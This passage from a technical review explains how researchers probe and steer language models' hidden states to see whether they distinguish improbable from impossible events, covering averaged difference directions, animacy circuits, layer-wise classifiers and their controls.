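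Kauf and colleagues represented each sentence by one hidden state. For BERT and RoBERTa, they used the state of the special marker that these models put before a sentence to summarise it. For GPT-2 and GPT-J, they used the state of an end-of-text marker placed after the sentence. They trained each classifier on nine tenths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, always keeping both versions of a pair on the same side of the split. Testing on new sentences is essential because hidden states are so long. GPT-J uses 4,096 numbers per token, and there are only 256 active sentences of the laptop type, so some choice of weights would sort those sentences correctly even if their labels were random.

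On the laptop sentences, the classifiers for late layers did as well as a classifier given each sentence's average human rating. On the nanny sentences, they rose above chance only at later layers and mostly did worse than the classifier given human ratings. The classifiers for model layers also labelled sentences one at a time, which a cut-off on sentence probability can't do.

Classifiers trained on laptop sentences lost accuracy on nanny sentences, while those trained on nanny sentences did about equally well on both types. Kauf and colleagues concluded that broken selectional restrictions leave a distinct trace in the model. A simpler explanation is also possible. A classifier can sort the active laptop sentences just by detecting whether the subject is inanimate. The nanny sentences offer no such shortcut, so a classifier trained on them has to learn something more general.

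The results for active and passive sentences support the same conclusion. Classifiers trained on one voice did much worse on the other, and worse than chance in early layers. A "lifeless subject" rule would produce this pattern because it fails in the passive. Classifiers trained on both voices did as well as those trained and tested on a single voice.

### A direction averaged from pairs of sentences

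Lepori and colleagues used a simpler method that leaves less room for such shortcuts, and they tested it on sentences unlike those they used to develop it. They started with the cake sentences from *Shades of Zero*, which fall into four categories ranging from probable (baking a cake in an oven) to inconceivable (baking it in a sigh). The "inconceivable" category also covers animacy violations, so it includes the laptop and medication sentences. The method has four steps.

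1. Take pairs of sentences from two different categories.
2. Run each sentence through the model separately and record the hidden state at the final full stop, at one layer.
3. Subtract the less plausible sentence's state from the other one, and average these differences over all the pairs.
4. For a new pair, multiply each sentence's state by the average, as in w·h above. The sentence with the larger result counts as the more plausible.

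The average difference is

v = (1/n) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

where n is the number of pairs and h₊ and h₋ are the states of the more and less plausible sentence. Lepori and colleagues computed one such direction for every pairing of the four categories. They used the same cake sentences to choose the layer.

An invented example with two numbers per state shows how this can succeed where probability fails. Suppose the first number rises with relatedness and the second with possibility. Three training pairs have the differences (2, 3), (−1, 2) and (−1, 4), which average (0, 3), so relatedness cancels out. If the state is (1, 2) for the guest sentence and (5, −1) for the medication sentence, their dot products with this average are 6 and −3, so the guest sentence ranks as more possible. But if the word's probability rose with the plain sum of the two numbers, the word would be more probable in the medication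 sentence, where the sum is 4, than in the guest sentence, where it is 3.

The numbers in a real model's states aren't labelled, and relatedness may not cancel out. In several of the cake sets, the possible ending is also the more closely related one, so the direction could partly reflect relatedness. The guest and medication pairs would show whether it does.

### Accuracy against sentence probability

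Lepori and colleagues tested the directions on the laptop and nanny sentences, the five-ending sentences, and a set about biological and other limits, such as someone being born with two wings. For the five models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability on every pair of categories, and sometimes much better. They also reliably sorted the laptop pairs, as probability did, and the guest and medication pairs, where probability was systematically wrong.

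Principal components, the directions along which a model's states vary most in ordinary text, also did well on the guest and medication pairs. Those pairs can be easy to tell apart from a model's internal states because the impossible noun is always lifeless and always comes last. Any direction that separates living from lifeless final nouns would sort them correctly. That rule fails on the active laptop pairs, where the sensible sentence ends with the laptop. The directions passed both tests, so they must reflect more than the last noun's animacy.

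The six smaller models gave mixed results. For them, probability separated probable from inconceivable sentences better than the directions did, which suggests that in a small model a direction learned from sentences about sighs doesn't reliably work on sentences about laptops. The results change between 1.5 and two billion parameters, but four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, so age and training data may explain some of the difference.

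On the cake sentences, inconceivable events separated from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found the same order whether they compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or successive stages in the training of one OLMo model. The distinction between improbable and impossible events also came last for surprisal.

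### Borderline cases

To test whether a model's states also reflect how people disagree about unclear cases, Lepori and colleagues measured each sentence's position along three of the directions (probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable). They used one regression to predict the share of people choosing each answer from these positions, and another to predict it from sentence probability. The table gives the actual share of adults who call an event possible and the shares predicted using Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters.

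| Someone is about to … | From the directions | From sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The 57% for the cloud is the regression's estimate, not a probability that the model itself gives. The whole column stays between 57% and 70% because the number behind these estimates contains little information about possibility. The directions did better across all three sets of human data and better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. They supplied three numbers and probability supplied only one, but principal components and random directions also supplied three and did worse.

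Each regression learned from people's answers to all the sentences but one, and then predicted that one. When the cloud sentence was left out, the car and road sentences were still in, so the regression may have learned about cleaning instead of possibility. A stricter test would hold out whole families of sentences, as *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) did with 17 families of contradictions, paradoxes and sensible controls. In this test, the directions also came from some of the same cake sentences whose human answers they later predicted. The table avoids this overlap because its sentences were not used to make the directions.

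The improbable-to-impossible direction, which matters most for a plausibility test, is also hard to interpret. It correlated with several things, including a sentence's likelihood, how easy it is to picture, whether it makes sense, and its grammaticality. By contrast, the probable-to-improbable direction closely followed people's likelihood ratings, and the impossible-to-inconceivable direction followed how easy a sentence is to picture.

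Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, applied the same averaging method to grammatical errors in 25 models. A direction learned from one kind of grammatical error worked on another in about 56% of tests, but on plausibility, truth and other non-grammatical properties in only about 11%. As a control that a plausibility study could also use, they learned the direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a direction tracking probability would give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

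### The connections behind an animate or inanimate ending

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce its expectation of a living or a lifeless noun. They used pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a noun like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for one like "storm". For each beginning, they averaged the model's scores for about 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average for about 450 lifeless nouns. A model passed a pair if the result was positive for the first beginning and negative for the second. GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 passed between 45% and 50% of 9,532 pairs, where guessing gives 25%.

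Using only the pairs a model passed, the researchers estimated how much each connection between its components contributed to the difference. They then tested the ranking directly. They ran the model on the "flooded" sentence, replaced the signals on the top-ranked connections with those from the "inspected" sentence, and measured how much of the gap this restored:

faithfulness = (patched score − "flooded" score) / ("inspected" score − "flooded" score)

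If the scores were 2 for "inspected" and −1 for "flooded", and the replacement raised the second to 1.55, faithfulness would be 2.55/3, or 85%. The smallest set of connections that reached 85% is called a circuit. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other models, which is large compared with the circuits found for other tasks. Disrupting the 20 most important connections brought faithfulness below 10% in every model, while disrupting any other group of 20 tested left it at 58% or more.

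To see whether the circuits handle animacy in general, the researchers changed the sentences, the possible answers, or both. The new sentences began with phrases like "Amanda was respected by some", and the new answers contrasted names of people with names of places, organisations and products. The table gives the accuracy in each test.

| Model | Circuit, new sentences | Circuit, names as answers | Circuit, both changed | Whole model, both changed |
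|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

When both changed, the whole models still did well but the circuits did not, so other parts of the models must also contribute. Qwen 3's circuit was by far the smallest and transferred worst to the new sentences.

This is strong evidence that the models use a verb's animacy requirement when they predict a noun. It is weaker evidence about impossibility, because both bridge sentences can end sensibly and the study left out every pair a model failed. A model could have such a circuit and still favour "medication" after "discovered by the" if the topic boosts that word more than the circuit boosts living nouns as a class.

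### At which layers a violation becomes detectable

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, compared the layers of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with the timing of the brain's response. They gave the model 1,520 sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes bread", half of which ended in a senseless word such as "sunlight", and used a classifier at each layer to tell the two kinds apart. They scored the classifier by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen senseless sentence above a randomly chosen sensible one. The score was reliably above the 0.5 expected from guessing only from layer 18 to layer 30, with a peak of 0.723 at layer 22.

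The researchers note a parallel with people, who on some accounts work out a sentence's structure before they judge its meaning. But the evidence for a late start is weak, because the classifier received only the average of all the numbers in the sentence's hidden states at each layer. Information in the early layers could easily be lost in that average. In the circuit study, the hidden states of verbs like "inspected" and "flooded" already formed separate groups before the first layer.

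The sentences used to test Phi-2 also include none with unlikely but possible endings, and their sensible and senseless endings are different words. "Bread" and "sunlight" differ in many ways besides what a baker can do with them. The score therefore can't show that the model distinguishes the impossible from the unlikely.

Lee's study of Gemma 3 found a peak at a similar depth, layer 18 of 34. A classifier there separated coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.79. The model's own answers about the same statements reached only 0.67, mostly because it called too many of them paradoxes. A gap like this between hidden states and outputs would explain the failures of probability scores, though the evidence comes from 85 sentences and one model.

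### Whether the model uses what a classifier can read

A classifier can succeed by reading something that plays no part in the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found direct evidence of this by restricting classifiers to the parts of the hidden state that most affect later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the restricted classifiers were much better at steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its hidden states. Ordinary classifiers relied partly on directions with little effect on what the model does.

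Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same split for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best detection direction was. This is mildly encouraging for Lepori and colleagues, whose directions are differences between averages, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test plausibility.

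Lepori and colleagues report some causal evidence, which they call preliminary. They added their directions, multiplied by five, to the hidden states of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 while the models completed 30 sentence beginnings. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma normally continued with endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When steered towards the impossible, it gave "new song" and "video game". Steering was not always this effective, and Llama still wrote of people hitting a ball with a bat or a club when steered towards the inconceivable. On average, the steered text's surprisal under the unsteered model rose as the target moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

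That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering hard enough in almost any direction makes text stranger. Lepori and colleagues compared steering with no steering, but steering in a random direction at the same strength would have been a better control. Sadeghi and Becker use a stricter method still, comparing directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

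*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) shows an effect on a model's judgements, whereas *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* and the steering of sentence endings both concern what a model writes. Models judged whether arguments were logically valid, which doesn't depend on whether their content is believable. Adding a plausibility direction changed these judgements, and adding a validity direction changed the models' judgements of plausibility. The effect was strong in at least one layer of nearly every model tested from three families.

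None of these experiments shows that a model draws on such a direction when it chooses between the guest and the medication. A tester could find out by removing the direction v, scaled to length 1, from each hidden state and scoring the pairs again:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If the model then favoured the medication even more, the direction had been lowering the scores of impossible endings, but not by enough to change which ending the model preferred. If the scores barely moved, the model would hold the information at the full stop without using it to predict the noun. Removing a random direction for comparison would show how much of any change comes simply from disturbing the model.
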